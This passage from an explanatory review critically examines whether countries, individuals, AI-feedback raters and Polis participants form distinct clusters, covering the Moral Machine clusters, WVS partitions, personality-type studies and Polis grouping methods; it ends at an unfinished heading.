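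A negative result would need some caution, because the 2001 gap rule often misses clusters that are far apart when there are only about 30 units, and even a survey of 90 countries has only a few countries in some zones. Computed groupings, such as the three country clusters in the Moral Machine experiment, avoid hand-drawn boundaries but still need the same comparison with a gradient.

The evidence so far reasonably supports the claim that nations cohere, with clear exceptions such as Uganda and Zambia, but not the claim that they form a few distinct blocs. Heritage shifts countries' values away from what their wealth would predict, especially on religion and authority, but the known shifts are modest and the zones are loose. "Protestant Europe" and "Latin America" are useful names for parts of the map, but there is no good evidence yet that gaps separate them from the rest of it.

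## The three country clusters of the Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when every option kills someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used the answers to sort 130 countries into three "moral clusters", called Western, Eastern and Southern. A clustering algorithm produced these groups, unlike the zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Other researchers have since used the clusters to design studies.

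### From web visits to nine scores per country

Between June 2016 and December 2017, 2.3 million people made 39.6 million decisions on the Moral Machine site. A full session had 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas tested each of six preferences (gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives), and one was completely random. The site also tested three more preferences, for a total of nine, by varying whether the car had to swerve, whether passengers or only pedestrians were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

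The score for each preference is the difference between two probabilities. For example, when a dilemma set young people against old people, respondents worldwide spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%, so the score for age is 0.49.

Awad and colleagues computed the nine scores for every country with at least 100 respondents and converted them to z-scores, so each preference has the same variance across countries. As a result, small differences in raw scores can count as much as large ones. Staying on course and sparing humans over pets have equal weight in the distance between two countries, even though raw country scores range only from about 0 to 0.1 for the first and from about 0.3 to 0.7 for the second.

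The respondents were volunteers, mostly men in their 20s and 30s who had gone to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population, only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. They didn't do this for other countries. Age, gender, education and the other traits they measured had little effect on individual answers, so differences in who visited the site probably don't explain most of the variation between countries. Those differences could still matter in countries where only a small, unusual minority took part.

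### The published clusters

| Cluster | Typical members | Preferences that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France, some places with French ties | Stronger preference for sparing women, the fit, the young and people of higher status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

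These contrasts describe the clusters but can't show that the clusters are separate, because the algorithm formed them from the same nine scores. The supplement also presents the higher correlations between countries in the same cluster as validation, which is circular for the same reason.

### Why Ward's rule won the comparison

Awad and colleagues used Euclidean distance and compared the Ward, complete and average linkage rules. They also ran k-means as a benchmark. For each number of groups, they computed the Calinski–Harabasz index and the silhouette.

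Ward's rule scored higher on the Calinski–Harabasz index than complete and average linkage for any number of groups below 20, but k-means scored higher still. This ranking is almost guaranteed because, for a fixed number of groups, the index rises as the within-group spread W falls. K-means and Ward's rule are designed to keep W low, while complete and average linkage are not.

On the silhouette index, by contrast, average linkage scored best below ten groups, and Ward's rule did better only with more groups than that. Awad and colleagues concluded that Ward's rule fitted relatively well overall and used it for the main analysis. But they published three clusters, and at three groups the best linkage rule depends on which of the two indices is used.

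The silhouette result doesn't make average linkage the right choice either, because average linkage can get a high silhouette by splitting off a few unusual countries and leaving nearly all the others in one group. But the result does show that average and complete linkage produced different sets of three groups, so the data don't contain three groups so cleanly separated that both methods would have to find them. Real but blurry clusters could fail that standard too.

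### Where the number three came from

The three clusters are the three large branches at the top of the Ward tree. Awad and colleagues used the two indices to choose a linkage rule, not the number of clusters. Neither index is defined for a single cluster, so the analysis never compared dividing the countries into three clusters with leaving them undivided.

"The Moral Machine experiment" also plots the countries on their first two principal components, where the three clusters occupy different areas. This plot adds little, because it leaves out more than half of the variation. Most of the published correlations between the nine preferences are weak, and the strongest is 0.65, between sparing more lives and sparing the young. Given these correlations, the first component holds about 27% of the variance and the first two together hold about 43%.

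Data without clusters would produce a similar picture. If the scores came from a single normal distribution with the same correlations, k-means with K = 3 would divide the points into three wedges around their center. The wedges would explain just under a quarter of the variance. Each would have its own profile, high on some preferences and low on others, and fill its own part of the plot. Ward's rule optimizes the same objective less exactly, so it would probably produce a rougher version of the same split.

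### The check against known cultural groups

For an outside check, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with nine cultural groups from the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used two measures. If n_ij is the number of countries that are in both computed cluster i and cultural group j, and N is the total number of countries, then

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_i \max_j n_{ij},\qquad \text{maximum matching}=\frac1N\max_{M}\sum_i n_{i,M(i)}$$

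where M pairs each cluster with a different cultural group. Purity lets several clusters match the same group. Suppose seven Latin American countries are split into clusters of four and three. Purity counts all seven as correct, while maximum matching counts at most four.

The purity was 0.5888 (63 of 107 countries) and the maximum matching was 0.5421 (58 of 107). Both values were far higher than for 1,000 random assignments of countries to clusters, so the moral preferences are associated with known cultural groups.

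The individual clusters are less tidy than this suggests. One contains only Kenya, and a single-member cluster is always pure. Another puts Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar with the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada. Brazil is in a cluster with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, while Turkey and Azerbaijan are in the main Latin American one, although Awad and colleagues say that the Latin American countries separate cleanly.

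A smooth gradient would pass this check too. Suppose 90 imaginary countries are evenly spaced along a line, and each successive ten form one of nine known cultural groups. An algorithm makes its first cut after the 14th country and another after every tenth country from there, so all its boundaries are in the wrong place. Its clusters still match the known groups for 58 of the 90 countries, giving a purity and a maximum matching of 0.64. Random assignments would usually score about 0.3 or less. The imaginary countries would score higher than the real ones on both measures, even though there are no gaps between their groups.

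In any comparison against shuffled labels, a better-than-chance result shows an association, but not gaps between clusters. The check also concerns nine clusters, while the article's main claim is about three. Agreement at nine clusters is not evidence for the three larger ones, because the Eastern cluster combines Confucian and Islamic societies, which are far apart on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

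### Sampling error in small countries

The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, but every country counted equally in the clustering. Awad and colleagues required at least 100 respondents per country, a minimum they call a rule of thumb.

At that minimum, the scores are very imprecise. If 100 people each complete one session, they face 200 dilemmas about fitness. When a share p of their decisions spares the fitter group, the country's score is 2p − 1, and its standard error is roughly

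$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}}\approx 0.07$$

With 100 respondents, a country's 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 wide. The scores of all 130 countries on this preference range only from about 0.05 to 0.25, so that country could belong almost anywhere in the range. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error would be about 0.02.

Such errors are more likely to blur clusters than to create them, because random noise tends to fill the gaps between clusters. But they can easily move a small country from one cluster to another. The 130 countries and territories include Monaco, Andorra, Martinique and the Isle of Man, which probably had few respondents.

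Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, give an idea of how much sampling error can matter. They used answers from another part of the same website, where 70,000 people judged three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, someone can save five workers from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death:

- In Switch, the trolley is diverted to a side track, where it kills one worker.
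- In Loop, the side track leads back to the main one, and the worker's body stops the trolley.
- In Footbridge, someone has to push a large man in front of the trolley.

Every country in the study had at least 200 respondents. In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (81% on average), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%). The gap between Switch and Loop seemed to vary by country, but this variation faded as samples grew, which suggests much of it was sampling error. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, so some national differences are probably real.

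### The missing stability test

The 2018 article calls the clustering pattern "fairly robust", citing the comparison of linkage rules and the check against cultural groups. Neither the article nor its supplement reports a bootstrap, a gap statistic or a comparison with data that have no clusters. The many other robustness checks, such as comparing answers given on phones and computers, test the worldwide preferences, not the clusters.

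One analysis comes close to a stability test. To check whether language had created the clusters, Awad and colleagues removed all answers given after the respondent had opened the written description of a dilemma, leaving only decisions based on the pictures. The same three clusters appeared, with small changes that mainly affected countries with French ties. This makes it less likely that the wording of the translations produced the clusters, and suggests that the French-related part of the Southern cluster is the least stable.

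But the second analysis used a subset of the same answers from the same countries, so the two results should be similar even if the countries form a continuum. Awad and colleagues also compared the two trees by eye and did not score how closely the trees matched.

The data, including individuals' anonymized answers, are public, so the missing tests can be run. An analyst could resample respondents within each country, rebuild the tree many times and report a Jaccard score for each cluster. Repeating the analysis with only countries with at least 1,000 respondents would show how much the clusters depend on small samples.

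### Signs of a gradient

The published results suggest what to include in a null model that has no clusters. Across 87 countries, individualism has a rank correlation of 0.50 with the preference for sparing more lives and 0.43 with the preference for sparing the young. The rule of law, income and economic inequality are also related to some of the preferences. The null model could resemble the one suggested for the WVS map, with scores that vary smoothly with these factors and with location, plus sampling error to match each country's number of respondents.

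The 42-country study also found a gradient in willingness to sacrifice one person. The United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. Willingness also rose with relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships. For Switch, the correlation was 0.67 across 23 countries and 0.95 across the six Asian countries with data. The trend among the Asian countries roughly predicted willingness in the others.

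This fits a continuum better than it fits separate Eastern and Western groups. But six countries are very few, and willingness to sacrifice is a much narrower measure than the nine preferences used to form the clusters.

### A later study organized by the three clusters

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, used the three clusters to test whether some findings from American research hold across cultures. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries, assigned each country to its Moral Machine cluster and analyzed the clusters separately.

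The first question was whether people object more to a sacrifice that requires personal force. In one version of the dilemma, a bystander uses a pole to push a man off a footbridge. In the other, the bystander flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man. Participants rated the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

The second question was whether personal force matters more when the death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a negative coefficient means the two factors together lower acceptability by more than the sum of their separate effects.

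The table gives results for the trolley dilemmas. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, and Bago and colleagues counted values above 10 as strong evidence.

| Result | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants before exclusions | 3,877 | 5,333 | 18,292 |
| Drop in rating due to personal force | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Bayes factor | 190 | 24 million | 80 |
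| Interaction, all exclusions applied | 0.03 | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| Bayes factor | 0.6 | 9.4 | 150 billion |
| Interaction, including people familiar with such dilemmas | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| Bayes factor | 2.9 | 3.1 million | above 10³⁰ |

Personal force lowered acceptability in all three clusters. The size of the drop varied, but based on the published effects and t values, differences this large would occur about 12% of the time if the true effect were the same in every cluster.

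The interaction is harder to interpret. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence for it in the Western cluster but inconclusive evidence in the Eastern cluster. This doesn't show that the clusters differ, especially since the Western sample was much larger. After all exclusions, which removed about 81% of participants, this analysis had 2,971 people in the Western cluster and 323 in the Eastern one.

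With those exclusions, the Eastern and Western coefficients are further apart than chance would easily explain. Including people who already knew such dilemmas shrinks the gap to 0.08, less than its standard error. In a second set of dilemmas, about a speedboat, the Eastern coefficient stayed near zero in both analyses but was too imprecise to establish a difference. The main analyses did not directly test whether effects differed between clusters.

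Even a clear difference would not have shown that the clusters are separate, because countries at different points on a gradient also differ on average. Bago and colleagues tested whether the interaction varies with a country's collectivism, which would be one such gradient, but the result was inconclusive. A more informative analysis would compare pairs of neighboring countries in different clusters with equally similar pairs in the same cluster. If the clusters are distinct, the pairs in different clusters should differ by more than the countries' wealth, individualism and location predict.

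## Types of people within and across countries

Surveys such as the WVS also let researchers cluster individual respondents. These surveys include a thousand or more people per country, so a gap in the data is much less likely to be due to chance in sampling than when researchers cluster 60 or 90 countries. But with samples this large, almost any partition looks stable, so the evidence for types of people has to come mainly from comparisons with data that have no clusters.

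### Two groups in each of 81 countries

*Endogenous Partitions*, by the economists Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg, divides respondents into groups by their answers, one country at a time. In its model, people prefer the company of others who share their values. The discomfort of dealing with someone different, called antagonism, equals the squared Euclidean distance between the two people's value profiles. Everyone joins the group where their average antagonism is lowest, and a partition is an equilibrium if nobody wants to switch.

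The economists use k-means to find these equilibria, but the match is not exact. K-means assigns each person to the group with the nearest mean, whereas a person's average squared distance from a group's members also depends on the group's spread, so some people could prefer a tighter group whose mean is farther away. More importantly, even the seven evenly spaced people from the first section have two equilibria, so finding an equilibrium is not evidence of distinct groups.

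In the latest survey wave, the average country had 193 usable questions and 1,558 respondents. The economists rescaled each answer to a 0–1 range, reduced the questions to 1, 2, 3 or 75 principal components, and ran k-means from 1,000 random starting points. They report the drop in antagonism, which equals the share of variance explained, 1 − W/T.

| Country | 1 component | 2 components | 75 components | Larger group (1 component) |
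|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 60% | 36% | 7% | 77% |
| Germany | 66% | 38% | 7% | 56% |
| United States | 69% | 41% | 8% | 69% |
| South Korea | 80% | 51% | 9% | 70% |
| Thailand | 85% | 69% | 18% | 66% |
| Average of 81 countries | 68.49% | 41.51% | 6.79% | 62% |

The headline figure of 41.51% comes from an analysis using two components. With 75 components, which the economists consider practically equivalent to using all of them, two groups remove less than 7% of the antagonism. People who agree on religion may still disagree about trust, immigration or the environment, and dividing them into two groups can't capture all of these differences.

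### What a continuum would give

Splitting a normal cloud without clusters into two groups along its first component removes 2/π of the variance along that component. If the first component held 65% of the two-component variance, this split would remove about 41.5% of the total, matching the 41.51% that the best two groups remove in the data. But the share must be lower than 65%. Groups formed on the first component alone remove 68.49% of the variance along it, so with a 65% share they would remove at least 44.5% of the total, more than the best two groups do. The share is therefore at most about 61% in a typical country, and a normal cloud would give at most 39%, slightly less than the observed 41.51%.

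The one-component results are simpler to compare because they don't depend on how the variance is divided among components. The average of 68.49% lies between the 63.7% for a normal distribution and the 75% for a uniform one. Two equal normal groups with means two standard deviations apart, the farthest apart they can be without a dip between them, would give 68.0%. A typical country's figure is therefore as consistent with a single flattened peak as with two heavily overlapping groups, and it gives no evidence of a gap.

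But individual countries differ a lot. Eight are below the normal figure, 63 between the two benchmarks, and ten above 75%: Chile, Colombia, Guatemala, Malaysia, Mexico, Montenegro, Nicaragua, South Korea, Tajikistan and Thailand. Cutting a symmetric, single-peaked distribution in the middle never removes more than 75%. Montenegro reaches 80% with groups of 54% and 46%, so its first component almost certainly has some other shape.

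That shape could be two separate humps or one lopsided hump. For example, if 30% of people had exactly the lowest score and the rest were spread evenly above it, the best split into two groups would remove 80% of the variance, with 58% of people in one group and 42% in the other. A dip test on the first component would help distinguish the two cases, and it makes sense to start with these ten countries.

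In South Korea, the share of people without a religion differs by 75 percentage points between the two groups. The groups also differ strongly on the importance of religion, belief in heaven and attendance at services, but are very similar on nearly everything else. They could be distinct clusters of religious and non-religious people without being two types of people in any broader sense.

The choice of questions also affects the result. For the United States, the five questions with the largest weights in the first component are about belief in hell, heaven and God, the importance of God, and religious faith as a quality to encourage in children. Several of these are yes-or-no questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, an evenly split yes-or-no question has a variance of 0.25, while a ten-point question with evenly spread answers has a variance of 0.10. Unless the analyst also standardizes the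 questions, a group of related yes-or-no questions can therefore dominate the first component and push people's scores toward its two ends.

The results for larger numbers of groups also look like those from a continuum. With two components, a third group removes roughly another 20% of the original antagonism, a fourth about 9% and a fifth about 6%. *Endogenous Partitions* concludes that most of the decline comes from the first two or three groups, but the same is true in a round normal cloud. There, two groups remove 32% of the spread, a third adds 22 percentage points and a fourth adds 10, almost the same additions as in the survey data.

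### A positive control without a negative one

To check their method, the economists pooled respondents from China, the United States and Zimbabwe and used it to sort them into three groups. One group contained 96.5% of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Six indices, including the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz, put the best number of groups at three or four.

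This shows that the method can recover large, known differences. But the three countries are on different continents and far apart in values, and the sample includes no one from the places between them, so good separation was likely even if values vary smoothly around the world. The result doesn't show how well the method works within one country.

A second check used German respondents from 1997. East Germans made up 65.2% of one group and 27.9% of the other, a clear association with substantial overlap. The economists report no comparison with artificial data that lacks clusters, either for the two checks or for the 81 countries. They would need an artificial dataset for each country, with the same correlations and answer frequencies as the real survey and the same reduction to principal components.

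### Fitted groups against religion, party and gender

*Endogenous Partitions* compares the 41.51% with the drop in antagonism when people are grouped by who they are:

| Grouping | Average drop in antagonism |
|---|---|
| Two groups fitted to the answers | 41.51% |
| Religion | 13.36% |
| Political party | 9.03% |
| Income | 4.39% |
| Ethnicity | 3.36% |
| Gender | 1.26% |

Groups fitted to the answers would do better even if values varied smoothly (see the first section). A fairer test would fit the groups to half of the questions and compare both kinds of grouping on the other half. Even if the fitted groups still did better, this would show that answers to different questions are related, not that there are gaps between the groups.

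In some countries, a familiar social division accounts for much of the antagonism that the algorithm's fitted groups account for. In Nigeria, ethnicity accounts for 22.5% of the antagonism, compared with 37% for the fitted groups. In South Korea, religion accounts for 41.7%, compared with 51.4% for the fitted groups.

### Stable divisions in the United States

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025) use the same measure in *Latent Polarization* to argue that the values-based division of the US public has been high and fairly stable for forty years, while the two parties' voters have moved apart and toward the two fitted groups. In the 2023 paper, dividing the public into two fitted groups reduces antagonism by around 40% throughout the period.

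A stable percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure is a ratio, so it would not change if every American's position moved twice as far from the average. The economists also recompute the principal components for each wave. If positions are normally distributed and two components are used, the measure depends only on how the variance is divided between them, and it stays between 32% and 41% as long as the first component accounts for 50% to 65% of the variance. It is also hard to tell what counts as "high" when the figure for the United States in the latest wave is 41% with two components and 8% with 75.

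The April 2023 draft of *Endogenous Partitions* reported a recent increase in antagonism between the American groups, but the May draft found no upward trend.

*Understanding Social Divisions in the United States*, a summary of the research by the same economists, reports that in 1981 Americans could be divided in two ways, either by moral and religious values or by views on institutions and the economy. By 2017 only the first division remained. This could reflect a real change in what divides Americans, but a continuum can produce the same pattern. If people are spread evenly over a rectangle, k-means can settle on splitting either side in half, as long as the variance along the long side is less than 1.5 times that along the short side. Once the rectangle is longer than that, only the split of the long side remains, even though there was never a gap between groups.

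The finding about parties is more reliable because it doesn't depend on whether people's values form two distinct clusters or one broad spread. Differences between party supporters accounted for less than 5% of the antagonism before 2000 and about 15% in the last decade, so party support became a better guide to people's values.

### How mixture models turn skew into classes

Psychologists and sociologists often look for types with mixture models instead of k-means. Latent class analysis fits a mixture to categorical answers, and latent profile analysis fits one to numerical scores. The usual profile model assumes that scores within each class follow a normal distribution. If the population's scores are skewed, one normal distribution fits poorly, and adding classes can improve the fit even when those classes don't correspond to separate populations.

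Analysts commonly choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+m\log n$$

The BIC is −2 ln L + m ln n, where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, m is the number of parameters and n is the number of people. Lower values are better. Suppose all the scores come from a single exponential distribution, which peaks at the lowest score and has a long tail above it. A second normal class adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a share) and raises the log-likelihood by at least 0.16 per person. With 50 people, the first term falls by about 16 and the penalty, m ln n, rises by only 12, so the BIC will usually be lower for two classes than for one. With 1,000 people, the first term falls by about 320 and the penalty rises by about 21.

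Larger samples yield more classes, as Hennig warned, because the gain in fit grows in proportion to sample size while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. Milder skew therefore also produces extra classes when the sample is larger. The model is working correctly when this happens, since several normal distributions describe a skewed distribution better than one does, but it is a mistake to interpret each of them as a type of person.

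In practice, analysts often stop adding classes for other reasons. *The Relationship between Childhood Trauma and Depression in Early Adulthood* sorts 1,059 people into classes by their personality scores. The BIC and two similar criteria kept improving beyond three classes, but the researchers rejected the four-class model because one class had only 29 members, below their minimum of 30 people or 5% of the sample. They reported three personality types. A minimum class size is a sensible way to avoid tiny classes, but it can't show that the population has exactly three types.

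The number of types also differs between studies. *Personality types revisited* reviews analyses of more than 1,000 people each, and several support five types while others support three. One team found three types among Germans and four among Australians. Studies could easily disagree like this if people vary along a continuum, but differences in questionnaires and methods could also explain it.

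Mixture models can also describe values across countries. The political scientists Lisa Blaydes and Justin Grimmer used one to identify seven cultural types among respondents in 57 countries. Such types can usefully summarize variation within countries, which national averages hide. But a better fit with seven types than with six would not show that there are gaps between them, especially when survey answers are skewed.

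### The dispute over four personality types

Personality research offers a fuller test of whether people fall into types. Psychologists usually describe personality by five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the trait scores of more than 1.5 million people from four datasets.

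*On “New” Personality Types*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes a study that began with a mixture of normal distributions, for which the traditional criteria suggested 13 clusters. The researchers knew that such methods produce spurious clusters, so they compared the data with a null model in which the five personality traits are independent of one another. They kept a cluster only if the density of people at its center was significantly higher than in the null model. Four clusters passed, which the researchers called average, self-centered, reserved and role model.

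This filter is far stricter than the BIC alone, and the team deserves credit for concluding that most of the clusters were spurious. But the null model has the same weakness as shuffling each variable separately: any relation between traits can raise the density somewhere. For a single normal distribution, the density at the center is higher than in the null model by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det R}}$$

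where R is the matrix of correlations. For five scores that all correlate at 0.3, the factor is 1.38. If researchers applied the same filter to value scores with these correlations, one normal cloud would contain a "type" at its center that was 38% denser than expected. Ordinary correlations may matter less for the personality data, since the researchers used factor scores, which analysts often construct to be nearly uncorrelated. Other kinds of dependence can remain.

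The first published objection came from Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and three colleagues, who found that only 42% of respondents in one of the four datasets belonged to any of the four types. According to Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour*, they urged practitioners to rely on traditional trait scores instead of the types. In a reply published in 2019, Gerlach's team shared the concern about using the types prematurely in personality assessment but stood by the computational findings. They pointed out that the critics agreed the analysis revealed four meaningful types.

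The 42% is a serious problem for assigning every person to a type, but less of one for the claim that some regions are unusually dense, because dense regions don't have to include most people.

Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, explained how the four types could arise without clusters. They generated artificial scores on two traits from a skewed distribution with a single peak, then applied the procedure of Gerlach's team:

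1. The best-fitting mixture needed seven normal components to reproduce the skewed shape.
2. Three of the seven had centers significantly denser than the null model, so the procedure classified them as meaningful clusters.
3. Only 45.5% of the artificial people belonged to one of the three.

The last figure is close to the 42% in the real data. Katahira and colleagues suggest that the "types" may be parts of the edge of one skewed distribution, which would explain why most people belong to none of them. For the error to occur, the traits must depend on each other as well as be skewed, because the null model already keeps the skew of each trait. The personality scores appeared to have both features. A limited range of answers on a questionnaire can skew scores, and rotating the factors, a standard step in factor analysis, can create dependence between scores that aren't normally distributed.

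The simulation shows that the filter can fail, but not that it failed on the real data. The simulation used two traits instead of five, and a different skewed distribution might have produced more or fewer false clusters. Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much skew affected the real results, and they consider the choice between types, dimensions and something in between still open. In response, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) accepted that skew can make their method detect false clusters, but argued that skew could not fully explain the departures from the null model in their data.

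A better null model would have one peak in five dimensions and match the real scores' skew and dependence between traits. Helgeson and Bair's single-peak null would be a start because it keeps the correlations, but it wouldn't reproduce every curved or uneven relation between traits.

The two sides may also disagree less about the data than the headlines suggest. In Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, Gerlach compared the clusters to lumps in pancake batter, where flour is everywhere but a little denser in some places. He placed the types on a continuum and said this makes it hard to count how many people belong to each. Four dense spots in a continuous distribution would be a real discovery about personality, but the density test doesn't check for sparse regions between them, so it can't show that they are distinct clusters.

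### What taxometric studies find

Taxometrics, which the psychologist Paul Meehl developed, is a family of methods for deciding whether a trait reflects a category or a dimension. One of them sorts people by one indicator, divides them into slices, and computes the covariance of two other indicators within each slice. Suppose there are two categories, with no relation between the indicators inside either one. If a share p of a slice belongs to the first category, the covariance in that slice is

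$$p(1-p)\,D_1D_2$$

where D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two categories' averages on the two indicators. The covariance is near zero in slices from only one category and highest where the two are equally mixed. With differences of two standard deviations on each indicator, it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A dimension typically gives a much flatter curve.

Skewed indicators can distort the curve and make a dimension look like a category. Later studies therefore generate two artificial datasets with the same distributions and correlations as the real data, one with categories and one with a dimension, and check which produces a curve closer to the real one. Taxometrics therefore resembles the null-model tests for clusters, with the advantage that the analyst simulates both hypotheses.

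In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) combined 317 findings from studies that had used such a comparison. Findings that favored dimensions outnumbered those that favored categories by five to one. After adjustment for subject matter, studies with the comparison were also nearly five times as likely to favor a dimension as studies without it. Most of this research concerns personality and mental disorders, so it is only indirect evidence about values. Taxometric methods also work best when they separate a single category from everyone else, and a population with five or seven types could produce a less recognizable curve.

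## Groups among raters and participants who judge AI outputs

Raters' judgments are used to train reward models and test finished AI systems. The usual method assumes that all raters have the same preferences, but real feedback often violates this assumption, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A single reward model may then learn a compromise that suits few raters.

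*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes dividing raters into K groups and training one reward model per group. It presents this as a trade-off, because a separate model for every user would be impractical.

Some evidence about rater groups concerns whether judgments differ on average by country, gender or age. Such differences can exist even if judgments vary smoothly across the whole pool. Other evidence concerns whether raters form distinct clusters, which may be unrelated to country, gender or age.

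### Differences between countries, genders and ages

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a framework for testing groups defined in advance. They measure agreement within a group mainly with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement between pairs of raters and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A matching measure covers pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside. The group association index is agreement within the group divided by agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with other people.

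The researchers test significance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters and recomputing the index many times. Each rater's judgments stay together, so the test accounts for one person judging many items.

The framework was applied to two datasets. In DICES-350, 104 US raters judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In D3, 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of 4,554 social media comments, with about 24 raters per comment.

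| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350: White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| DICES-350: Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | No |
| DICES-350: Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |
| D3: Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
| D3: North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
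| D3: Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes |
| D3: Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbors) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | No |
| D3: Sinosphere, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 | Yes |

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender mattered on its own. In D3, several regions and age groups clearly differed from the rest. But agreement is low everywhere. Two North Americans agree only slightly more than a North American and an outsider do, so a rater's region poorly predicts their judgments. The index is the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, so it can be large even when both are low, as with older raters from the Sinosphere.

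Like any test that shuffles outside labels, this one can show an association but not a gap between groups. Some of the differences are matters of degree. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high agreement among White men to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". These men may simply have a higher threshold for calling something unsafe.

A later study, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), measures how much of the polarization in ratings is attributable to known groups. It also compares the result with random divisions of the raters, but uses a one-sample t test. An ordinary t test tests whether the observed value differs from the average of the random ones, so with enough random divisions, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Counting how many random divisions match or exceed the observed value avoids this problem.

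Individual raters also differ reliably. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines how annotators explain their labels. It shuffles the annotators' names among the answers to each item 5,000 times, which keeps the answers intact but breaks any link between annotators and their habits. After correction for multiple tests, 15 of 20 features in one dataset and 18 of 20 in another varied more between annotators than chance would explain, though most of the effects were small. Stable clusters of raters require stable personal habits, but raters who vary along a continuum also have such habits.

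### How Polis turns votes into opinion groups

Polis is an open-source platform on which participants vote on short statements and can add their own. Governments have used it for consultations, and AI developers have used it to collect public views on how models should behave. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds opinion groups:

1. Put the votes in a matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
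2. Fill each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and drop participants who cast fewer than seven votes.
3. Reduce the matrix to two principal components.
4. Multiply each participant's position by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p the number that person voted on. Otherwise people with few votes would bunch near the center.
5. Run k-means in this plane for each K from 2 to 5, and choose the K with the highest silhouette.

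For speed, the software first merges participants into up to 100 small clusters and then groups those. It changes the number of groups displayed only after a new K has been best four times in a row. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret.

The search starts at two groups, so it will always find at least two in a continuum, and often exactly two. If opinions are spread evenly along a line, the silhouette score is 0.63 for two groups, about 0.59 for three, and lower for more.

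*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) audited 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. The grouping method would also produce two groups from many smooth distributions of opinion, so this result does not establish that the public usually splits into two camps.

The number of groups also depends on the order in which votes arrive, because each update starts from the previous one instead of clustering all the votes afresh. When Gelauff recomputed the number from the final votes, it matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Changing the random starting point had almost no effect, so the grouping can look stable in that test and still depend on the history of the conversation. The exported data don't include that history, and Gelauff could not reproduce the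 reported groups.

The best-known Polis conversation, about regulating Uber in Taiwan, may have contained distinct clusters. Small and colleagues report two groups among 1,238 participants, one for Uber and one against. The first principal component explained 22% of the variance and the second 6.2%. But the organizers had invited Uber drivers and taxi drivers, which could have left people with moderate views underrepresented. A later Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation produced five groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), and five is the most the software can report.

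### The public-input constitution

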